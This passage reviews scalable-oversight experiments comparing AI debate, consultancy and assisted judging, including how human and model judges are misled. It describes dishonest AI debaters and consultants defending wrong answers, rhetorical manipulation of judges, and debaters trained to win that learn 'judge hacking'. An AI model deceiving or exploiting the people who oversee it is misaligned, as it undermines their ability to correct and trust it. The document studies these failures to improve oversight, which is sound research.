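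The skill of the debaters is harder to assess. Khan and colleagues found that model judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were. Accuracy was lower when people judged debates between two weaker models than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, though the questions were different. Skill therefore matters, but the writers of 2022 were experienced professionals whose work scored well. Nobody has had judges read their arguments alongside those of the New York debaters, so it is not known whether the New York debaters were better at the task or just had more chance to reply.

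Hiding the story is probably the most important change, though no study has isolated its effect with human judges. It makes an improvement easier to detect because it lowers the score that judges can reach without the debate. Judges in 2022 could already get about two thirds of the answers right after 90 seconds with the story, while the New York judges started with almost no idea of the answers. The New York judges still finished at 84%, compared with a little over 70% for judges who saw both the story and the arguments in 2022. Hiding the story cannot explain that difference, because taking information away does not by itself make people more accurate. The New York judges may have read the arguments more carefully because they had nothing else, or had better arguments to read, or been better judges with more time. The questions also differed, which is why Michael and colleagues warn against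 comparing the absolute scores.

The comparison conditions differed even more. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant quotes, while the New York study tested whether two opposed experts are better than one. Both results can be true, and an experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that they are. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates containing only quotes, only arguments, or both. It did best with quotes alone and worst with arguments alone, since free text gives the dishonest debater room to lie. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy here too, even though debate as a whole clearly succeeded. People might make better use of arguments than GPT-4-Turbo did, but of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

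On this reading, debate helps on QuALITY largely because two opposed people choose the evidence, and the 2022 judges got that benefit from the excerpts whether or not they saw the arguments. A team could test this fairly easily by taking finished New York debates, showing some judges the whole transcript and others only the quotes, and giving half of each group 90 seconds with the story. If the arguments helped only the judges who couldn't see the story, the brief view of the text would explain the failure in 2022. If the arguments helped nobody, the comparison condition, in which judges saw the excerpts without the arguments, would explain it.

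### How judges went wrong in New York

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. The percentages for debates fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, which gives these approximate counts:

| What happened | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% | 11 |
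| The dishonest debater appealed to a mistaken intuition of the judge's | 29% | 7 |
| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% | 6 |
| The honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 5 |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| The judge ended the debate right after changing their mind | 8% | 2 |

A judge who stops after one round has read only two opening speeches, written by debaters who hadn't seen each other's. The judge is in the same position as the 2022 judges, except that they could check the story, and neither debater has had a chance to expose a lie. Stopping right after a change of mind causes a similar problem, because the judge has just adopted a new line of reasoning, perhaps because of a single quote, and the debater it hurt can't respond. In the debate about "The Cool War", the judge moved from 50% to 70% for the wrong answer after the opening speeches,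 so ending the session there would have added another wrong judgment.

One proposed fix is to make judges wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. At best, this would have corrected eight of the 24 wrong verdicts and raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%. The gain would probably be smaller, because some judges would stick to the wrong answer and others might be talked out of a right one. It is also unclear how much early stopping contributes to errors. Judges have good reason to stop early in easy debates, so one would need to know how often they stopped after one round and were right. Another suggestion is to increase the reward for accuracy relative to the penalty for another round.

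None of these studies tests either remedy on its own. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds partly because the New York judges tended to stop early. Accuracy was 4 points higher in Khan and colleagues' debates, but the debaters, the judges and much else also differed. To isolate the effect, a team would have to use the same debaters and questions throughout, letting half of its judges stop when they liked and making the other half wait.

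More skilled honest debaters should in principle overlook less evidence, but Michael and colleagues note that dishonest debaters would improve too, so a gain is not guaranteed. The models in Khan and colleagues' study could read the whole story and still overlooked evidence. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, often repeating old ones when a decisive passage was available. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, a problem that more skill would only partly solve.

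Khan and colleagues tested combining several judges' verdicts as a general remedy for mistakes. When they weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether this worked because different judges made different mistakes or because it evened out the debaters' performance. Accuracy in consultancy also rose, but stayed below that in debate.

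### Length limits

The New York team chose its limit of 750 characters after pilot sessions. With a higher limit, debaters didn't always use the space, and with a lower one they sometimes struggled to make a complete argument. Consultants could write twice as much, which evened out the amount of text per round, but consultancies lasted longer, so the average debate was only 68% as long. The better results of debate therefore can't be due to extra reading.

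Khan and colleagues gave debate and consultancy transcripts the same maximum length. Debaters had 150 words per speech and consultants had 300, so both kinds of transcript had at most 900 words over three rounds. They hadn't done this in their first experiments, and introduced it to rule out the possibility that debate was winning because two speakers supply more text than one, but debate still won. In another trial, they compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350, and accuracy at both lengths stayed within the range of their other experiments.

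Length can also favour one debater over the other. In the one-turn study of 2022, every ten extra words in the argument for an answer made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose it, whether or not it was correct. Model judges also preferred longer speeches, even when they were weaker. A maximum length only partly prevents this, because one debater may use the full limit and the other only half. Khan and colleagues asked their models for 100 words and rejected drafts that were much shorter or longer.

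### Verified quotes

A judge who can't see the story can't tell when a debater has invented a quote. In Khan and colleagues' system, debaters mark each quote, and a program searches the story for the same words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The program shows the judge whether the quote is verified or unverified, and judges are told not to trust unverified quotes. Because the words must match exactly, a quote with a harmless copying error gets the same label as an invented one.

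A genuine quote can still mislead. For example, Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours trouble for America, but the judge also needed to know that he later frames them. The New York interface helps by listing all the quotes beside the transcript in the order they appear in the story. It can't show what neither debater has quoted, so the judge relies on the opponent to quote the missing context. These experiments are also a weaker guide to debates on other subjects, where there may be no source that both sides accept and a program can search.

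### Order, instructions and timing

The first speaker can frame the question, and the second can build a story around what the opponent has already said. Speaking second especially helps a dishonest debater, who has to invent a convincing account, so the New York debaters wrote their openings at the same time. They took turns afterwards because that made the debate easier for the judge to follow. Khan and colleagues had both sides write simultaneously in every round, which removes the advantage of speaking second but means that each debater always replies to the previous round.

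The judge still has to read one speech before the other, and may favour an answer because of its position. When the judge is a model, researchers can show it each debate twice, with the sides swapped, and average the results. Human judges would remember the first reading, so Khan and colleagues randomised the positions for them instead.

They also gave both debaters the same instructions apart from the assigned answer. If a model trained to be honest is told that its answer is wrong and that it should be deceptive, it may simply concede. Judges would then get nearly every question right, and the experiment would not test whether they can detect a serious attempt to mislead them. The researchers recommend that experimenters judge some sessions themselves without knowing the answers, which quickly reveals concessions, repeated quotes and debaters who ignore each other.

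Response time is a less obvious clue. In a debate, showing the judge both speeches together hides which debater took longer to write. This doesn't work in a consultancy, which has only one speaker, so a long pause may make the judge suspicious. A team could release every reply after the same fixed delay, long enough for a consultant to think of a good lie.

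## What should assisted judges be compared with?

Law students who checked debt-collection cases with an AI assistant made fewer mistakes than students who worked without it. But the assistant on its own was almost as accurate as the students who used it. The assistant therefore helped the students, but it is much less clear that their work made the results more accurate than the assistant's alone.

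Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, recruited 66 students to decide whether each case met seven legal requirements. On average, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the assistant 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. The researchers did not show that assisted students' lead over the assistant alone was statistically significant. Most cases met most requirements, so by the study's counts, a reviewer who approved everything would also have been right about 94% of the time. That reviewer would have missed all 89 unmet requirements. Assisted students caught about 75 of them, and unaided students about 67.

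A court deciding whether to adopt the assistant should compare assisted reviewers with unaided ones, because its staff now work unaided. Scalable oversight requires a harder comparison, with the model alone, because a person and the model they supervise should do better together than the model does unsupervised.

### What each comparison tests

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | Whether the help is useful to the judge |
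| The model alone | Whether the judge adds anything to the model |
| A judge who always accepts the model's answer | Whether the judge's effort achieves more than blind trust |
| Consultancy with assigned sides | Whether the method protects judges from an expert who is wrong half the time |
| Consultancy in which the expert chooses the answer | Whether the method improves on ordinary advice |
| An expert with full access to the material | How much room for improvement is left |

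A judge who accepts every answer gets the same score as the model tested alone, provided the model gives the same answers in both cases. It may not, because a model may change its answer when the judge questions it. Accepting every answer is right only half the time in an ordinary consultancy, and it is impossible in a debate, where the judge hears both answers.

### Bowman's sandwiching experiments

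Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could get better answers out of an unreliable assistant than it gave on its own. They used four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of high-school to professional level exam questions in many subjects, and from QuALITY. For QuALITY, people had five minutes per question, which is too short to read the whole story.

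The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for accuracy. The participants chatted with a language model that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have raised the unaided score.

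The instructions were frank about the assistant's faults. They warned that people who simply asked it for the answer would get less than three quarters right, and set a goal of 80% or 90%. Participants could ask for quotes and search the story to check them, request the best case for and against each option, or have the assistant criticise its own replies. The instructions also recommended clearing the conversation several times, because the assistant tended to stick to a mistake once it had made one. These are the percentages of correct answers:

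| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat people alone by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the reading questions. They also beat the model alone, but the margin depended on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers from it. When the researchers asked the model directly, the margin was about 18 points on both tasks. When the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version an automatic rater scored highest, the margin fell to about 10. A team that tests the model alone with only one simple prompt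 may therefore credit the person with an improvement that better prompting would have produced.

Combining votes also changes the comparison, because four unaided people whose votes were weighted by confidence matched the best model score on the exam questions. Judging by the expert figures, help from the model appears to have closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and a little under two thirds on the reading questions. But the 90% expert figure for the exam questions is the dataset creators' guess at how a committee of experts would score, not a measured score.

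Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants on each of the two tasks because a sandwiching study needs participants who know less than the model. The two they excluded scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% and 57%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing such people makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help.

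They also told participants the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real supervisor. Participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so they probably learned little from the feedback. Still, the researchers point out that because of it, participants didn't have to work out for themselves whether their methods were reliable.

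Help made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy of 75%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions but was right on only 81% of them. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was too weak for high-stakes use, and presented the experiment as a demonstration that such studies were possible. They also noted that the model had, in effect, some training for the task, because multiple-choice questions are common online.

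### Answering what you know

Bowman and colleagues thought participants did well partly by cross-examining the assistant. For example, participants reported asking about each option separately and clearing the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, obtained the transcripts and found reason to doubt this explanation.

On the exam questions, participants wrote an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they didn't consult the model at all, and less accurate when they had cleared the conversation at least once. The same patterns appeared in a repeat of the study with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This would raise their score above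 what either they or the model would get alone, even if they couldn't tell when the model was wrong.

The message counts don't prove it. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and participants might have done even worse on them without cross-examination. A simple calculation is more telling. Suppose that participants knew some answers for certain and guessed among the four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they would have had to know about 43% of the answers. If they had accepted the model's answer on all the others, and it was right 57.2% of the time there too, they would have scored:

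43% + 57% × 57.2% ≈ 75.6%

They scored 75.4%. The two figures are close partly by luck, because people have partial knowledge and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. But the result shows that simple deference could produce a gain of this size.

Deference explains the reading results less well. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the reading questions, and they argue that people who had no time to read the story couldn't have known the answers. Some did find answers by skimming, but the same calculation predicts a score of only about 72% on these questions, and participants actually scored 76.8%. They could also check the assistant's claims by searching the story for a quote or a name, which they couldn't do with the exam questions.

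Deference becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answer on the rest, and the model is equally accurate on both sets of questions.

| Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy of the two together | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% + 70% × 70% = 79% | 9 points |
| 95% | 30% + 70% × 95% = 96.5% | 1.5 points |

In general, if the person knows a fraction *k* of the answers and the model is right on a fraction *m*, the gain is *k*(1 − *m*). The person knows the same amount in both rows, but the better model makes fewer mistakes for them to correct. Scalable oversight is about the 70% of questions that the person can't answer, and on those questions accuracy is the same as it would be with no supervision.

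The strategy can even lower accuracy if people overestimate what they know. Suppose the person is right on only 90% of the questions they feel sure about. They would still gain 6 points with the weaker model, but with the stronger one they would score 93.5%, 1.5 points worse than if they accepted every answer.

Researchers can test whether assisted judges do more than defer to the model by recording each judge's answer and confidence before giving any help. They can then calculate what the judge would have scored by keeping the confident answers and taking the model's answer for the rest. An assisted judge who beats that score has done more than defer.

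### Two attempts to beat the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer on their own. Each question was about contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, and had two possible answers.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people on Prolific, gave each four questions, and let them chat with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of each person's four correctly. Participants received the questioning strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful. Half also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before chatting.

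According to the longer preprint, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation with the model and 71% afterwards. They scored 16 points higher with the model's help than alone, but 4 points lower than the model alone, which scored 75%. This shortfall was statistically significant overall and in the group that saw no prepared arguments, which scored 69%. The group that saw both arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

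Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information by questioning the model in different ways. But their overall score of 71% means that they also rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, so they lost more by distrusting the model than they gained.

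Participants in the first experiment had spent about seven minutes on each question and had no other source to check. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave people more time and access to the web in the second. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. A session went like this:

1. The participant states a probability for each answer.
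2. The participant reads an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing only that such answers are right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The actual figure was 75%. Half of the participants also get six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.
3. The participant gives new probabilities, researches the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, and then gives final probabilities.

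The group with research questions scored 73% and the group without them 74%. The difference was not significant, and neither were the differences on two other measures chosen in advance, both based on the probability that participants gave to the correct answer. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer, despite spending about 1,700 hours on research in total, at 20 minutes a question.

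A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. This raises the possibility that some careful researchers do better without an AI answer, but the group is much too small to show that GPT-4's answers were useless, and the experimenters didn't assign people to it at random.

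### Confidence after research

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what you already believe. Many participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One, who couldn't make sense of the legal material, "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

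Some of this may have been reasonable. If a search would probably have exposed a mistake, finding nothing is evidence that there isn't one. But these searches were poor at exposing mistakes. Experts reviewed the research questions that GPT-4 had written for the 12 problems it got wrong, and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants may have overestimated how thorough their search was without favouring GPT-4's answer in particular. To separate these explanations, a team could have some people research each problem before seeing the model's answer and others afterwards.

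### What the null results show

Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and don't show much about how promising scalable oversight is in general. They didn't test a debate with several rounds. Their questions had only two possible answers, their participants were not experts, and the research questions were often unhelpful. They designed the second experiment to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between the groups, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. In the first batch of participants, the group with research questions did slightly worse than the other group. This difference disappeared in the second batch, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for correct answers and changed the instructions.

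In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, cited by Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but usually did better than either when the people were better. The overall disadvantage was not present in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so it may not be permanent.

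### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The New York debates and those of Khan and colleagues did better than consultancies in which the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues think this even split probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have also criticised its use as a benchmark.

Rough figures from New York show how much the even split matters. Judges there were right about 90% of the time with an honest human consultant and 60% with a dishonest one, which averages out at 75%. Suppose that those two figures stayed the same but the consultants were honest 85% of the time:

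85% × 90% + 15% × 60% = 85.5%

This is slightly higher than the 84% that judges scored after human debates. The two scores would be equal if the consultant were honest 80% of the time. The calculation is only an illustration, because judges who knew the consultant was usually right would be less suspicious. They would probably accept more correct answers and be fooled by more wrong ones.

The even split does have advantages. Researchers get as many sessions with a wrong expert as with a right one, whereas an expert who is right 95% of the time would be wrong in only five of every hundred sessions. Judges also can't do well by trusting the expert blindly. And a team worried about deliberately deceptive AI systems has good reason to test the worst case. A study can keep these advantages and report accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, so that readers can work out the average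 for whatever error rate they think realistic. But the even split cannot show that debate is better than asking a generally reliable expert.

### Letting the expert choose

In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed a tougher comparison called open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. In his version, developers also train the expert to be convincing, using the judge's confidence in its answer as the reward. Kenton et al. and Recchia et al. used untrained experts, which should be easier to beat.

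Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were language models, ran the comparisons side by side. Debate beat consultancy with assigned sides on every kind of task. It also helped most judges when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but every judge did best when it could simply read the article. Even a weak judge made better use of the full text than of a debate about it. On tasks without a hidden article, the result depended on the judge:

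| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The researchers consider the middle two judges the most informative about scalable oversight, because Gemma may have been too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters no more capable than itself.

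They then looked at what happens when the expert chooses its side. They selected the existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. For debates, they likewise followed the debater assigned the model's own choice. That choice was right on 88% of the tasks with a hidden article, 84% of the other text tasks and 71% of the tasks with images, so a judge who always accepted it would have had the same scores.

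With this change, debate no longer led in overall accuracy. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Debate still had a large advantage when the model had chosen the wrong answer, because judges were much better at noticing the mistake when an opponent argued against it. However, judges in debates also accepted somewhat fewer of the model's correct answers.

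Overall accuracy can hide this difference. In an invented example, an expert is right 88% of the time. Judges using one method accept 95% of the expert's right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. Judges using another method accept 88% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones.

| | Overall accuracy | Expert's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Accept nearly everything | 84.2% | 5% |
| Reject more, including some right answers | 82.8% | 45% |

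Someone who needs the best answer today should choose the first method. A developer who uses the verdicts as training rewards may prefer the second, because the first would reward the model for 95% of its mistakes. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues consider open debate less likely to reinforce errors. However, they didn't train any models on the verdicts, and their debaters' earlier training in honesty may have made them poor at defending wrong answers.

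There is slight evidence of the same pattern in people. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, showing participants an argument for each answer made them more accurate when the model was wrong, with no clear loss of accuracy when it was right. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the two arguments amounted to only a one-turn debate.

Recchia and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy by a frontier model. A direct test would let a current model choose its answers and randomly assign judges to read either its explanation or a multi-round debate. The questions would have to be hard enough for the model to be wrong fairly often, or the judges would have few mistakes to catch.

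## How do judges' prior beliefs and biases affect the outcome?

Judges in the story debates started with almost no opinion because they had never read the story. That makes the results easier to interpret, but people who supervise AI systems will often have opinions about medicine, politics or technology. Irving and Askell worried in 2019 that a debater would learn to appeal to a judge's biases. Three later teams made belief or bias part of their experiments. Two recruited judges who already had beliefs about the topic, and the third rewrote debates to exploit common weaknesses in human judgment.

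### Opposing views on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who disagreed about COVID-19. They screened 650 people on Prolific and chose 68, half with mainstream views of the disease and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether a homemade cloth mask is worse than a surgical one at blocking germs. A judge who was sure that masks work could still get that claim wrong.

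GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultants. It had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask it questions over three rounds. Most judges took part in many sessions, which gave 448 debates and 448 consultancies. These are the percentages of correct judgments:

| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
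| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Both conditions started from about the same level, so it is fair to compare where they finished. Debate led by a statistically significant 10 points overall. It led by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics was not significant.

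Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics, but the two groups responded differently to consultancy. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges gave up the right answer in 46 of 76 sessions and sceptics in 25 of 64. People who distrust scientific authorities may also distrust an AI adviser, but that is only a guess.

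The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the others before any session began. A judge's general view of COVID-19 was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would get a specific claim right. The results show that debate can help people with different outlooks, but they are weaker evidence that debate can overturn a false belief. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only language models judged those.

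### False beliefs about technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* linked beliefs more closely to the questions by using statements that a person's general view of a technology made more or less plausible. Before the debates, participants with a true general belief were right about the specific statement 61.7% of the time, and those with a false general belief were right 20.0% of the time.

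Debate raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. These results do not establish that debate is significantly better than consultancy, because finding a significant change in only one group does not show that the two groups differ significantly.

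In the debate group, 53 of 92 judges (58%) finished with the right answer, compared with 39 of 80 (49%) in the consultancy group. The difference is 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. The debate group's result is also not clearly better than guessing, since coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

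Much of debate's apparent advantage in accuracy gains comes from where the groups started. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the debate group and fell by 2.5 in the other. A difference that large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time, before any correction for the number of comparisons in the study. But the debate group was 10 points less accurate before anyone had read a debate, and a group with more wrong answers has more to correct. Even if judges changed their answers at random, more of them would move from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

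The groups differed in makeup too. Of the debate judges, 49% held a false general belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges. Comparing like with like helps debate a little:

| General belief | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70.2% of 47 | 58.3% of 48 |
| False | 44.4% of 45 | 34.4% of 32 |

Debate leads by 10 to 12 points in each row, but even the combined difference could easily be due to chance. The two conditions also differed in pay and in how much work judges had to do.

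In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one subject and then answered a question about a different subject within the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the judges who answered about the subject of the debate. The benefit may carry over to related questions, as the researchers infer from this result, but the difference between the two groups could plausibly be as much as 13 to 15 points in either direction, and 58.4% is not significantly better than chance.

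### Correcting mistakes and keeping right answers

A rise in accuracy can come from judges correcting their mistakes or from judges holding on to answers that were already right. The percentages in both studies allow the two to be separated:

| Study and method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
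| Technologies, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technologies, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, consultancy corrected mistakes at least as often as debate did. Debate did better because far fewer of its judges abandoned a right answer. In the study of technologies, this difference is much too large to be explained by chance alone, although the comparison was chosen after seeing the results. The COVID-19 study shows the same pattern, which makes the finding more convincing.

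Splitting the COVID-19 consultancies by the consultant's side helps to explain it:

| COVID-19 sessions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Honest consultant | 75% | 10% |
| Dishonest consultant | 19% | 51% |
| Debate | 45% | 15% |

When a judge starts with the right answer and meets a dishonest consultant, nobody defends that answer. In a debate, one debater always defends it, and judges who started out right kept their answers almost as often as they did with an honest consultant. But the other debater defends the wrong answer, so judges who started out wrong changed their minds much less often than they did with an honest consultant. Debate is therefore most useful to a supervisor who already has some good judgment and cannot rely on the adviser.

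Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the study of technologies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, counted as 0 or 1. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

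### Rhetoric aimed at human weaknesses

The researchers at Brown University who wrote *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did not select judges by what they believed. They tested whether a debater could win votes with techniques that have little to do with the truth. Their detective debates had six speeches. Each side told the story using facts that suited its case, then accused its suspect, and then replied to the other side. The researchers wrote a plain version of each debate and then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four ways:

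| Technique | What the debater does |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Presents one interpretation as the starting point and keeps coming back to it |
| Fallacies | Relies on a faulty form of argument, such as pretending that there are only two possibilities |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language |
| Verbosity | Gives a longer argument with an additional reason |

The researchers applied each technique sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. With 4 plain debates and 64 rewritten ones, they could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of arguing for the truth.

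Across all four techniques, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker's side when it had the rewritten speeches, and 49.7% chose it when the other side had them. The average shift towards the manipulated side was half that gap, or 8.6 points. The 95% interval was 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the pooled effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant. Only about 75 people judged debates with each technique, so the study was too small to show which of them work.

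Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it is also the hardest to call a bias, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason and extra facts from the story. A judge who finds three reasons more convincing than two may be weighing evidence sensibly. Lengthening the speeches without adding reasons or facts would have been a cleaner test.

In the plain debates, where neither side used a technique, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker's side. If the techniques helped whoever used them, that share should have risen when the first speaker used one, but it was 66.9%. The share changed noticeably only when the second speaker used a technique. The plain debates had only 72 judges, so the true effect could still be equal on both sides, as the published analysis assumes.

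How the researchers selected debates also limits the result. They used a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models, and they revised the others until they also swayed one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of techniques that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness may sway judges less. This selection is quite realistic for AI training, because a debater rewarded for winning will also keep only what works.

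Warning judges about rhetoric would probably help only if they also had some way of checking the evidence. After giving their verdicts, 55% of participants who read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased argument, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side. They chose that side less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. The manipulated side was accusing the real culprit in half of the debates, so distrusting it was as likely to mislead a judge as to help.

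### Does the first speaker have an advantage?

Judges in the Brown University study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. This order effect, which the researchers call substantial, is much larger than the effect of the techniques they were testing.

The first speaker plausibly had an advantage, because the judges had not read the story and the first speaker introduced the characters and chose which facts the judges heard first. But the researchers fixed the speaking order within each story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. A difference in results between the two orders could therefore be due to one pair of stories being harder.

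Accuracy did vary a lot between stories. These figures cover the 242 judges who explained their verdicts in English:

| Story | Who accused the culprit | Judges right |
|---|---|---|
| "Our Quarterback Is Missing" | First speaker | 72% |
| "The Diamond Necklace" | First speaker | 66% |
| "The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy" | Second speaker | 51% |
| "The Missing Briefcase" | Second speaker | 29% |

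The last two stories had the same speaking order but still differ by 22 points. If order made no difference, the two easiest stories would both fall into the first group one time in six. The published figure is less than one in a thousand, but it counts hundreds of judges as separate evidence about order when the study had only four stories to compare.

The same problem affects the finding that judges who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Of the 56 judges who said they had relied on it, 53 had read one of the two easier stories. In "The Diamond Necklace", the real clue was the marks of a high heel in a carpet, so noticing the physical evidence more or less meant noticing the answer.

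A team could test whether order matters by producing each debate twice, with a different side opening each time, and randomly assigning judges to the two versions. This is easier when both debaters write at the same time, because the researchers can swap the order of the speeches without changing the text.

### Judge hacking and juries

If judges make predictable mistakes, a debater trained to win may learn to cause them, which researchers call judge hacking. The debater can do this without saying anything false, by finding whatever persuades that particular judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Wells and colleagues saw this when they trained debaters by rewarding them for convincing a weaker model. They got more accurate answers in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

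The Brown University results show that people have weaknesses of this kind, but not how much harm these would do in training. The researchers gave the technique to only one side, whereas in training both debaters would learn it. If jargon works equally well for true and false answers, its effects cancel out and the judge chooses as before. Techniques that help a liar more are the danger. For example, pretending that there are only two possibilities is most useful to someone who wants to hide a third. The results don't distinguish between these two kinds of technique, because no debate had both sides using the same one.

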